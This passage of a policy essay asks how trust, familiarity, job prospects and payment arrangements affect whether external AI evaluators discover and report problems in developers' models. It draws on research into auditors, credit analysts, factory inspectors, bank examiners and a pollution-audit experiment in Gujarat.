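Personal trust is an unreliable protection, so an evaluator might want everything in writing. Some researchers argue that this would backfire, because a detailed contract implies that the other side might cheat, and a partner who has behaved well may take it as an accusation. Formal requirements then replace the goodwill they should have supported. *Competence- and Integrity-Based Trust in Interorganizational Relationships* (Connelly, Crook and colleagues, 2018) sets out this argument, which goes back to Macaulay (1963) and to Sitkin and Roth (1993).

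Poppo and Zenger (2002) found the opposite in a survey. As Zaheer and Harris describe it, companies with more complex contracts also had more trust, measured by norms of flexibility, solidarity and information exchange. Contract complexity and trust were both associated with better performance, and the survey didn't support the idea that one replaces the other. Partners who know each other well can foresee more of what might go wrong, so they have more to write down. Van de Ven and Walker (1984) also found no support for the claim that monitoring and formal rules destroy trust. However, Moorman and colleagues (1993) found that more formal organisations inspired less trust.

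The disagreement may come partly from treating different kinds of trust as the same. Connelly and colleagues cite Lui and Ngo's finding that detailed contracts sped up projects and raised satisfaction when partners trusted each other's competence, but slowed projects and lowered satisfaction when partners trusted each other's goodwill.

To test the distinction on a larger scale, Connelly and colleagues combined 150 samples covering 37,366 relationships between organisations. They looked separately at the cost of setting up an agreement, which they measured mainly by how detailed its contract and controls were, and the cost of running the relationship afterwards. Their term "integrity-based trust" covers a partner's motives, honesty and character, so it is close to goodwill trust. Each figure in the table is the change in cost, in standard deviations, associated with a rise of one standard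 deviation in trust.

| Kind of trust | Cost of setting up the agreement | Cost of running the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +0.08 | −0.05 |
| Integrity | −0.07 | −0.51 |

Companies that trust a partner's competence write slightly more detailed contracts, and those that trust its integrity write slightly simpler ones. These findings concern how trust affects contracts, so they can't settle whether contracts damage trust. Still, if honest partners found contracts insulting, companies that trust each other's integrity would probably write much simpler ones, but the difference is tiny.

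Evaluators have more reason than ordinary businesses to put their agreements in writing. Partners who strongly trust each other's integrity tend to leave their agreements short and open-ended. An open-ended clause on publication causes no trouble while the results are good, but it determines r once they are bad. The content of the terms matters as well as their detail, since OpenAI's requirement of written approval before publication was also a contract term, and it could lower r.

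Knowing which clauses a contract needs takes experience. Gulati and Sytch cite Mayer and Argyres (2004), who found that companies failed to anticipate contractual problems and added terms only after something had gone wrong. Evaluators could learn faster by telling one another which clauses they wish they'd had.

### When trust saves on checking

The largest number in the table is the effect of integrity-based trust on running costs, about ten times that of competence-based trust. Connelly and colleagues estimate that, on a $100 million contract, one standard deviation more trust in the partner's integrity would save about $1.7 million, while the same increase in trust in its competence would save about $170,000.

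Much of the saving comes from checking less. Running costs include monitoring the partner, renegotiating terms and settling disputes, and Connelly and colleagues expect a company that trusts its partner's integrity to carry out fewer and less rigorous reviews and audits. A manufacturer may be right to check less if its partner is honest. But an evaluator's job is to check, so the reduced checking that counts as a gain in Connelly and colleagues' data would be a fall in d.

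People judge a partner's competence one area at a time, but they tend to assume that a partner who is honest about one thing is honest about everything. For example, an evaluator who has found a developer frank about cyber risks may accept its written answers on biological risks without asking for the records. People forgive a single piece of poor work, but one dishonest act is enough to make them see a partner as dishonest. This gives a developer a strong reason not to lie to an evaluator, but only if the evaluator checks enough to catch a lie.

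The effect on r is even harder to infer from these data. Some of the surveys that Connelly and colleagues used asked whether a supplier was honest and whether it kept the buyer's "best interests in mind". The first question is about integrity in Mayer's sense, and the second is closer to benevolence. A developer could give an evaluator the highest score on this scale because the evaluator always tells the truth or because it is reliably gentle, and these have opposite consequences for the reader of a report.

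### Shared goals and close ties

Shared goals seem a safer basis for cooperation than friendship. Zaheer and Harris list two surveys, by Morgan and Hunt (1994) and by Young-Ybarra and Wiersema, in which shared values and good communication increased trust. Morgan and Hunt also found that trust made disagreements between partners more productive. That would be valuable in an evaluation, where the developer and evaluator need to argue about whether a test result is real. Gulati and Sytch found that the same shared history produced more trust between organisations that were similar, for example in how flexible their cultures were.

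An evaluator and a developer may both want AI to be safe, but a serious problem found just before a launch can still divide them. Jap and Anderson (2003) found that personal trust between partners improved performance, joint profits and the prospects of a lasting relationship, but that these benefits shrank as one partner became more opportunistic, or willing to exploit the other dishonestly. Personal trust therefore helps least when a developer is acting opportunistically, which is when an evaluator most needs something to rely on. The study looked at the partners' own results, but it suggests that the working relationship between evaluator and developer should not depend on two people getting on well.

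A shared goal is useful only if the developer and evaluator define it more narrowly than "safety". If they agree in advance which result would justify delaying a release, they have a common standard to apply when there is pressure to release. An evaluator that reports a breach of that standard is then doing what both parties asked it to do.

Partners also behave better when they expect to deal with each other again. In the game theory that Zaheer and Harris describe, a company cooperates when it expects to gain more from future business than from cheating now. This keeps buyers and suppliers honest. Between developer and evaluator, the prospect of future work may raise d by encouraging the developer to share information. But it can also lower r, because the evaluator might stay silent to keep the developer's business, as DeAngelo's auditors might to keep a client.

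Close ties can also turn nasty. Uzzi (1997), whose work Gulati and Sytch recount, studied 23 companies that made women's dresses in New York. Exploiting a close relationship often led to a vendetta. One interviewee said that a man betrayed by a friend would "stay in business just long enough to get even". Gulati and Sytch consider fear of such revenge a useful deterrent to cheating. In an evaluation, however, a developer's staff could easily see a critical report as a betrayal, especially if they had confided in its author. Fear of their reaction would then lower r.

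Socialising may do harm even without a betrayal. Poppo, Zhou and Zenger (2003) found that a longer history of social contact was associated with worse performance, though keeping promises and communicating openly reduced the damage. Perhaps companies stay loyal to people they like when they could find better partners. If so, the harm to d and the risk to r have the same source.

### Researchers who work with companies

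Some recent work is closer to AI evaluation because it concerns researchers who need data or access from an organisation with its own priorities. *Bridging Boundaries* (Menking, Elswah and colleagues, 2025) discusses research on trust and safety, the field that studies how people use the internet to harm others. Its seven authors draw on their experience in universities, companies, government and nonprofits rather than on a systematic study.

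Researchers employed by technology companies usually work under non-disclosure agreements, and their employers discourage them from publishing findings that could hurt the company's reputation or profits. Even inside the company, managers may ignore results that don't fit other priorities. External evaluators who sign similar agreements take on part of the same problem. METR carried out its early tests of GPT-4 under such an agreement.

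Menking and colleagues recommend that partners agree in a written memorandum, before they start, on publication, data ownership and what happens if one of them leaves. They also advise revisiting the memorandum when the project changes. Agreeing early matters for evaluation because a developer has less reason to resist a generous publication clause before anyone knows what the evaluator will find.

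Their advice on choosing partners needs more adaptation. They suggest looking for people who share the project's goals, judging by what the candidates have published and advocated. This makes sense for a joint project, but a developer that chose its evaluators this way could end up with ones who have never criticised it, which would select for a low r. A record of publishing unwelcome results is a better qualification for an evaluator, though not every developer will look for it.

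A shared goal doesn't guarantee that people will do the work it requires. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 researchers between March and August 2025. The researchers build AI tools for people with few resources, working with hospitals, charities and government agencies. The interviews and the team's own experience covered 38 projects. Both sides wanted to help the same people, but the researchers' careers depended on publishing novel papers quickly, while the partner organisations needed working systems. Building those systems took months of engineering that wouldn't help the researchers publish. One researcher described adding methodological improvements that weren't useful, just to get practical work published.

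Evaluators with academic ambitions may face a similar pull. A clever new way of breaking a model makes a better paper than repeating a standard test, even if the repeated test is more likely to reveal that a safeguard has stopped working. This would lower d for reasons unrelated to the developer. But researchers who need publications also have a motive to report striking failures, so the same ambition might raise r, though only for dramatic findings. Majumdar and colleagues didn't study evaluators, and most of their interviewees were academics in rich countries, so this risk is plausible but hasn't been measured.

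### Why these findings transfer only partly

Researchers throughout this literature measure success by asking the partners whether they are satisfied, how much they sell or whether they met their goals. Companies are usually the best judges of that, because they live with the consequences. But a developer and an evaluator could both be happy with their work together after missing a dangerous capability, or after finding one and keeping quiet, and these measures would not count either case as a failure.

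Evidence from buyers and suppliers is only indirect evidence about AI developers and evaluators. A buyer soon learns whether a component works, so if trust leads to careless checking, the effect eventually shows up as worse performance. An evaluator may never learn which problems it missed, so a study could find that trust improves cooperation, with more meetings and quicker answers, even though the evaluator found no more problems than before.

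Many of the surveys also covered only one partner. Gulati and Sytch, for example, surveyed Ford's and Chrysler's buyers but not the suppliers. Graebner, Lumineau and Fudge Kamal (2020) point out that researchers have often assumed trust to be mutual, which lets them question a single informant. A developer that trusts its evaluator shares more, which helps the evaluation, but an evaluator that trusts the developer checks less, which harms it. Averaging the two levels of trust would hide any difference between them, and the imbalance of power makes a difference likely.

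Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Connelly and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish when trust developed, and good results may well lead to trust rather than follow from it. A developer that has received three clean reports will probably trust the evaluator that wrote them, whether the reports were clean because the models were sound or because the evaluator had a low d or a low r.

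To learn about r, researchers need cases in which someone found a fault and then had to decide whether to record it. Auditors and inspectors routinely make that decision, and researchers can compare those records with the faults that were present.

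## How familiarity affects an inspector's judgement

Financial auditors often have to judge questions that the rules don't settle, such as whether a client's proposed way of valuing an asset is acceptable. AI evaluators face the same kind of decision when a model behaves badly in a test that may have been unrealistic. An evaluator who would never hide a clear violation can still lean towards the developer in cases like these.

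### Taking the client's side

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five short cases that had no clear answer under American accounting rules. They told half the auditors that the company in the case had hired them, and the other half that they were working for a potential investor in the company. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

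A line in a questionnaire produced that gap. There was no real client or fee, and nobody had to defend their answers. The auditors also had reasons to be strict. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The evidence isn't overwhelming, though, because a gap this large would turn up by chance in about one experiment in 27 even if the role made no difference.

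A second experiment tested whether people know when they are favouring a client. The 112 paid volunteers were in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a fictional company. After advising their clients, the agents wrote an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. They earned a bonus if it was close to a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

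The agents had nothing to gain from slanting a private estimate, so they probably believed what they wrote. They also had little idea how much their role had affected them. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by an average of $0.13 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents earned their money. Some received a fixed fee, some shared in their client's result, and some depended on the client to give them more business. These differences had no significant effect on the agents' private estimates but did affect their public advice. Agents who hoped for more business accepted their client's valuation unchanged only 17% of the time, compared with about half the time in the other groups. However, two-thirds of the changes they suggested moved the figure further in the client's favour. An evaluator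 that often disagrees with a developer may likewise be less independent than it seems, depending on which way it disagrees.

The third experiment tested the effect of familiarity itself, with every agent receiving a fixed fee. Some agents never met their clients, some sat next to them but exchanged only paperwork, and some first chatted with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. Getting acquainted made no significant difference. Agents who never met their clients showed less bias ($1.4 million, against $3.5 million for the others), but that gap could easily be due to chance.

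The experiment had only 56 agents in three groups, so it might have missed a real effect, and a short chat is a poor substitute for months in the same office. The experiment with German auditors described earlier did link affinity for a client to smaller corrections. Still, people seem to start favouring the side they work for before they have had time to like anyone on it.

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) had already proposed a theory of how this happens at work, called moral seduction. According to the theory, pressures build up gradually, and professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. The later experiments support the claim that people are unaware of their bias, but were too short to test whether it builds up over years.

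Unconscious bias is difficult to guard against because it operates before an evaluator decides whether to report anything. An evaluator might have all the evidence and honestly conclude that it doesn't amount to a serious problem. In that case d falls, however good the access was. A contractual right to publish won't help, because the evaluator doesn't think it has anything to publish. Someone without ties to the developer would have to judge the same evidence independently.

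### Auditors and executives from the same university

In *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?*, Guan, Su and colleagues (2016) used hand-collected data from China to identify auditors who had attended the same university as their clients' executives. These auditors were more likely to issue favourable opinions, especially about companies in financial distress.

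Companies whose executives had attended the same university as their auditor were more likely to have to correct their profits downwards later. They also reported higher discretionary accruals, the part of profit that depends most on managers' own estimates, and investors reacted less to the profits they announced. A favourable opinion from a fellow graduate could reflect better information, since executives may speak more frankly to the auditor, who might then learn that the company is sounder than it looks. But if connected auditors had simply been better informed, their opinions should have held up well.

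The ties were not randomly assigned, so companies with something to hide may have looked for auditors connected to their executives. That would change the explanation but wouldn't make the audits more reliable.

CUHK Business School's *Guanxi and Auditing* summarises this research and a companion study of audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's auditors. Auditors with social ties to committee members were also less likely to issue a critical opinion, and their criticisms tended to be milder. This matters for the White House accord because outside evaluators report to a committee of the developer's board, and an evaluator with no friends among the managers may still have some on that committee.

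The damage was smaller when the audit firm was large or far from the client. CUHK Business School suggests that large firms have more reputation to lose and better methods, and that distance weakens personal bonds. Most specialist AI evaluators are small, and embedding them deliberately removes the distance. However, the effect may be smaller outside China, which the researchers chose partly because law enforcement there is weak and personal connections matter a great deal in business.

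### Inspectors who return

The best evidence on repeat visits comes from factory inspections. Global brands pay auditing companies to check whether their suppliers follow rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses one such company's records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

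The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so differences between good and bad factories could not explain the results. They also accounted for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next. The auditing company mostly assigned staff by language and availability, so it is unlikely to have sent familiar auditors to the factories that were improving fastest.

An average audit recorded 6.5 violations. When the team included someone who had audited the factory before, the average was 6.2, about 4% fewer. The records can't show whether returning auditors overlooked violations or saw them and left them out. Short and colleagues think either is possible. Auditors may concentrate on the problems they found last time, and may also come to see things as the managers do.

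A 4% effect would make little difference to the value of a clean AI evaluation. In the earlier example, the evaluator who was close to the developer and free to report had a d of 0.8 and an r of 0.95, which multiply to 0.76. Reducing that by 4% gives 0.73, and the chance that a clean report hides a serious problem rises from 5.7% to 6.3%. Better access could easily make up for this loss. But Short and colleagues counted every violation equally, and familiarity might have a larger effect on the serious ones, which do a factory more harm when they come out. Many teams with a returning auditor also included new people, so a team made up entirely of returning auditors might do worse.

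General experience had the opposite effect to experience of a particular factory. Short and colleagues' coefficients imply that a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the auditing company would record about a fifth more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year. Training also raised the count, by about one violation for every seven extra courses. Replacing a skilled returning auditor with a novice would therefore probably reduce the number of violations recorded. An equally skilled auditor who hasn't been to the factory before would be a better replacement, but few AI evaluators have such people to spare.

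Government inspectors may also become more lenient over time. Short and colleagues cite research in which lasting relationships led inspectors to give companies the benefit of the doubt and impose milder penalties. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat showed that payment is a separate influence on inspectors.

### Hoping for a job

AI developers are obvious future employers for the people who evaluate them. Credit rating agencies have the same problem. Their analysts judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, and many later work for companies they have rated.

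Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared the ratings given by analysts who later joined companies they rated with those of other agencies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings. Cornaggia and colleagues found no sign that the analysts did this for other companies they covered, so they weren't simply generous or bad at their work. Lourie (2019), in *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, studied analysts who advise investors on shares. In the year before a company hired them, their forecasts and recommendations were also biased, in ways that looked like attempts to win its favour.

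An analyst who admires a company may both rate it too highly and want to work there. Readers get an inflated rating whether or not the analyst struck a deal with anyone.

But the prospect of a better job can also make people work harder. Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's who had produced 24,406 ratings of securitised debt (bundles of loans sold to investors). She measured accuracy by how much a separate Moody's team later corrected each rating. Prestigious investment banks were 78% more likely to hire an analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average, a rise of 5.5 percentage points.

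Kempf then looked at times when analysts' chances of getting a bank job changed for reasons outside their control, such as a jump in banks' demand for staff. When those chances rose by one standard deviation, ratings became 38% to 44% more accurate.

Kempf's results are consistent with the findings on favouritism. Optimism about one bank's deals improved an analyst's chances of a job at that bank, but general optimism didn't improve the chances of being hired. An earlier version of her paper found that departing analysts were more accurate than their colleagues in general, but not on securities from their future employers.

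Kempf expects that a broad ban on such moves would reduce analysts' effort more than a ban on joining only the companies they had recently rated. She wants regulators to weigh that lost effort against the reduction in favouritism. Her reasoning probably applies to AI too, but less well. The analysts could impress many banks with accurate work, whereas an AI evaluator who wants to work for a leading developer has only a few to choose from and may already be evaluating one of them. In that case, even a narrow ban would rule out many of the attractive jobs and could weaken the incentive Kempf found for doing good work.

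### New auditors and old ones

Most research on financial audits has found that auditors do worse work when they are new to a company, which suggests that familiarity does not only do harm. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) compared clients of the six largest audit firms, matched by industry and size. Companies that had employed their auditor for two or three years had lower-quality financial reports than those that had employed theirs for four to eight years. Quality was no lower after nine years or more.

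*Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* (Singer and Zhang, 2018) reviews many studies with similar results. For example, Myers, Myers and Omer (2003) linked shorter relationships between auditors and clients to lower-quality earnings figures, and Carcello and Nagy (2004) linked them to more fraudulent reporting. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002) found that just before a company went bankrupt, newer auditors were less likely to warn that it might fail.

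Internal reviews at one large audit firm gave audits of listed companies lower marks in the first year with a client than in later years, according to a 2015 study by Bell, Causholli and Knechel. A summary by IFAC, the international accountants' federation, adds that first-year audits took significantly more hours. Both differences probably arose because the auditors had to learn how the client's business worked.

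However, troubled companies may quarrel with their auditors and change them more often. Short relationships would then be correlated with bad accounts even if new auditors were as good as long-serving ones.

Singer and Zhang tried to avoid this problem by studying misstatements, or errors in accounts that the company later had to correct. They measured how long the auditor had been in place when each error began and how many annual reports passed before it ended. Because they measured tenure at the start of the error, the error's length could not have affected it. Errors were 9.4% shorter under auditors with short tenure than under those with medium tenure, and 6.4% longer under those with long tenure.

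During the first ten years of a relationship, each extra year of tenure made an error last about 2% longer. An error that would last two years if it began in the auditor's first year would therefore last almost five months longer if it began in the tenth. After ten years, Singer and Zhang found no further significant effect.

The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 forced its clients to find new auditors, whether or not their accounts were sound. Researchers found that accounting errors that began under Andersen ended sooner than those at similar companies that kept their auditors. The new auditors' fresh view may explain this, but Andersen had become notorious, so its successors probably checked its old clients with unusual care.

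Singer and Zhang could only study errors that someone eventually found, and they didn't know whether the auditor had found them. Their results are therefore an uncertain guide to d. An auditor who never discovers an error, or who knows about one and never discloses it, doesn't appear in the data.

Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, give a simpler explanation for much of the disagreement. Companies and auditors that stay together for a long time already differ from other pairs at the start, in ways that also affect measures of audit quality. When Zhou and colleagues followed the same pairs over time, they found no evidence that quality changed. This is probably the best test of tenure itself, and it weakens the case against new auditors as much as the case against long-serving ones. But quality could also stay flat because gains in knowledge offset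 losses in scepticism, with d and r moving in opposite directions.

Regulators have had to act without a clear answer. In 2014 the European Union required listed companies and some others to change audit firms after ten years, although countries can allow extensions. The US Congress blocked a similar plan in 2013. American law instead requires audit firms to replace the partner in charge of each audit after five years.

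The evidence on replacing audit partners is no clearer. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt, Sharma and colleagues) found lower-quality financial reports during a new partner's first two years. But *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) found no evidence that quality generally declines the longer a partner stays, which casts doubt on the reason for replacing partners. *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting* (Cheynel and Zhou, 2024) estimated a model of the whole audit market in which longer tenure makes audits cheaper and better.

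Changing individuals also leaves some incentives in place. The European Commission argued that a new partner would still feel pressure to keep a long-standing client of the firm. Similarly, new staff from an AI evaluator might have no friends at the developer, but their organisation would still want access to the next model. Any rotation rule for AI evaluators needs to specify whether it is meant to address friendships or the organisation's dependence on the developer.

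### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic has compared the six METR employees working inside the company to resident bank examiners. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, have long kept teams of examiners at the largest American banks. These examiners read internal reports, question employees and check how the bank measures its risks. They can tell managers to fix a weakness, and their agencies can fine the bank, remove an executive or order the bank to stop a practice.

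The comparison describes the access fairly, but the history of bank examination is not reassuring. After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had failed to deal with the dangers building up in the banks. His team's 2009 report, based on interviews with people at the Fed, describes supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and so were less aggressive in looking for problems and making the banks fix them. Supervisors relied on the banks' cooperation for information, which gave them a reason to avoid confrontation.

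The report also criticised the Fed's own culture, in which employees were afraid to contradict their superiors and the search for consensus weakened examiners' findings. Similarly, managers at an AI evaluator who value their relationship with a developer may soften a colleague's findings before the developer sees them.

Beim's evidence consists of interviews about a failure everyone already knew about, and it doesn't compare resident examiners with visiting ones. So it can't establish that working inside the banks caused the deference. But it suggests that d and r can fall together when an inspector depends on the goodwill of the people it inspects.

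The biggest difference between bank examiners and METR's staff is their legal powers. Federal law entitles examiners to examine all of a national bank's affairs and to question its officers under oath, and lying to them can be a crime. METR has only the access that Anthropic has agreed to give it. The supervisors in Beim's report were deferential even though they had legal powers, so an evaluator without such powers has more reason to be careful about causing offence.

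Bank examiners receive their salaries from their agency. Banks supply some of that money through compulsory fees, but a bank can't withhold its fee over a finding it dislikes. METR has a similar protection because it takes no money from AI companies, although it depends on donors and on free computing power from those companies. The comparison fits Accenture much less well, since Anthropic pays for its work directly.

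The teams also differ in size. Press reports in 2012 put about 110 examiners from the two agencies inside JPMorgan Chase, compared with six people at Anthropic. Anthropic is much smaller than the bank, which had roughly 260,000 employees at the time, so six people may not be a small team for its size. But six people can't cover as many specialisms or watch as many projects at once. Even with about 110 examiners, JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion that year on trades they had failed to stop.

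Since the mid-2000s, the law has also generally required a senior examiner of a bank to wait a year before working for it. No such law applies to AI evaluators, so any waiting period has to come from their contracts or their employer's rules.

METR can publish its findings, which is an important advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but can't veto them. However, a bank examiner's agency can act on a finding without making it public, while METR can do little more than persuade Anthropic or publish. If METR's staff soften a finding, no agency can enforce the original version.

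### Which ties matter most

The clearest warning sign is an inspector's hope of working for the developer under evaluation. Two studies of analysts found bias towards the particular company that later hired them. Kempf found a related pattern, although she also found that job prospects in general had benefits. The next clearest sign is a personal tie to the developer's executives or directors. The evidence for this comes mainly from China, but later corrections to the accounts make an innocent explanation hard to sustain. Both problems concern individual inspectors, so an evaluator can often deal with them by giving the work to someone else.

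According to the experiments, working for the developer by itself biases evaluators, and it may affect even those who have never met anyone there. The bias affects the whole team, so replacing one member won't remove it.

Knowing the developer's systems probably helps an evaluator. A lack of this knowledge would explain why first-year audits take longer and receive lower marks, and an evaluator can gain it without befriending the developer's staff. Skill gained elsewhere is safer still. The factory auditors with more experience and training recorded more violations, and those gains didn't depend on knowing a particular factory.

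Researchers have not settled whether a long relationship between two organisations affects an inspector's judgement. The studies of financial auditors disagree, and the most careful one found no effect. Previous work with a developer is therefore a poor reason to reject an evaluator, although a 4% drop in recorded violations is enough reason to include someone new in the team. Researchers know even less about evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff for months, because the factory auditors only visited and the laboratory volunteers had just a few minutes to get to know each other.

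## Choosing and paying the evaluator

Many of an evaluator's ties to a developer exist before the work starts, so the easiest time to deal with them is during selection. Selection involves four decisions, best made in this order: which candidates have the skill, which have a disqualifying conflict of interest, who chooses among the rest, and who pays.

### Screening for skill

No generally accepted qualification shows that someone can evaluate an advanced AI model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the business of checking AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and discusses the case for turning it into a profession.

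*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors with deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialist knowledge of subjects such as biological weapons. Few organisations have all of this, so the paper suggests that a lead auditor hire specialists as subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit. Whoever screens for conflicts of interest then has to check the subcontractors too, since a lead auditor with no ties to the developer could leave most of the work to a subcontractor that has them.

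Credentials are a weak guide to an evaluator's discovery probability, d. A better test would be to give each candidate an older model with known faults and count how many the candidate finds.

### Screening for conflicts

Brundage and colleagues also propose conflict-of-interest rules, mostly from financial auditing. The table lists the main rules and the difficulty of applying each one to AI.

| Tie to the developer | Proposed rule | Difficulty |
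|---|---|---|
| Shares | Lead auditors hold none directly, and other team members disclose theirs | Former employees of private companies can't easily sell their shares |
| Dependence on one client | No client supplies a material share of an audit firm's revenue | With so few leading developers, the usual limits of 10% or 15% may be too strict |
| Consulting | Audit firms keep it strictly separate from auditing | Firms large enough for big audits often sell consulting too |
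| Job moves | People wait before moving in either direction | Long waits would exclude many experts |
| Payment that depends on the result | Forbidden | The auditor may still hope for more work |

AEF-1, the voluntary standard mentioned earlier, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, SecureBio and five other organisations founded in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. Disclosure is easier to comply with than a ban, but it leaves readers to work out how much a conflict matters. Evaluators can't help them much in judging this, because people tend to underestimate their own bias.

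Existing evaluators played a large part in writing both sets of rules. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, so its rules probably exclude few of the organisations now doing the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that auditors who meet its rules will still hope for future work or continued access. No screening rule can remove that hope while the developer decides whom to invite back.

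### Who picks from the list

AI developers choose their own evaluators, as is common in other industries. In every auditing market that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of when they wrote *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the audited company hired its auditor directly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which lets each developer decide whether to have one.

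A developer knows which skills an evaluation needs and whom it would trust with confidential information. But if developers choose their evaluators, an evaluator can win work by being known as lenient. Some developers might prefer a strict evaluator because they want people to believe the report, and Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that pollution auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Whether a developer prefers a strict evaluator or a lenient one probably depends on what it expects the evaluator to find.

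The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also seems to leave the search to the developer. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, companies that sign the code must undergo independent external evaluations, at least to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. The exception for companies that can't find an assessor makes sense because the field is so small, but it gives a developer that dislikes all the available evaluators a reason to decide that none of them is qualified. A public list of qualified evaluators would make that decision harder to defend.

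The European Commission can also evaluate models itself, in which case the developer doesn't choose the evaluator. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit, welcomed draft rules that would give the Commission every level of access that a developer's employees have.

Evaluators with their own money can decide which developers to approach. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators already choose work based on how risky a system seems and how much they would learn. This is a sensible use of scarce staff, but it could leave gaps where the work is dull. Developers can also refuse to work with an evaluator. By the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI worked with them less consistently.

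A regulator or an independent fund could choose evaluators by their record of reporting problems. But it would need enough expertise to judge that record, and a government might favour evaluators who share its politics.

Choosing the evaluator by lot avoids having to decide whom to trust. Nobody can pick an evaluator for being lenient, and evaluators gain nothing from seeming lenient. However, a random draw doesn't account for how well an evaluator suits the job, so every evaluator in the draw has to be good enough to do it.

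### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays the evaluator comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. The factories in the experiment hired and paid private firms to do these audits.

Gujarat already had rules for plant auditors much like those now proposed for AI. Audit teams needed relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified them every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly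 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, starting in 2009, that covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the existing system as a control group. The other half got a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
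- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

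Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of the control plants, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported with the plants' actual emissions under each system.

Auditors at the control plants were making up results. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust and soot from boilers, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

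The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reports remained, since 39% of the dust readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limits at a plant under the new system. This shows that the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. An evaluator's reporting probability, r, therefore depends partly on who hires the evaluator and who checks its work. The new system probably raised d as well, because auditors who had been skipping measurements now had a reason to take them.

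Plants under the new system responded by cutting pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations below the control plants' level about six months after the last audits. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so an honest report posed the greatest risk to the dirtiest plants. Honest reports on AI models may change developers' behaviour less, since the White House accord carries no penalties.

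Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

### Which parts of the package can be separated

The sample was too small to test the four parts separately, so the experiment can't show what random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. There is some separate evidence for accuracy pay. When it began, the pollution levels that auditors reported at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, after falling for most of a year. But all auditors under the new system got accuracy pay at the same time, so another change that season could explain the rise.

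The separate evidence on back-checks is weaker. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had just been back-checked reported more accurately at control plants, probably because they realised engineers might visit those plants too.

Higher fees alone probably did little to make reporting more honest. Firms that worked under both systems had the extra income whichever plant they were visiting, yet they reported more honestly only at the plants under the new system.

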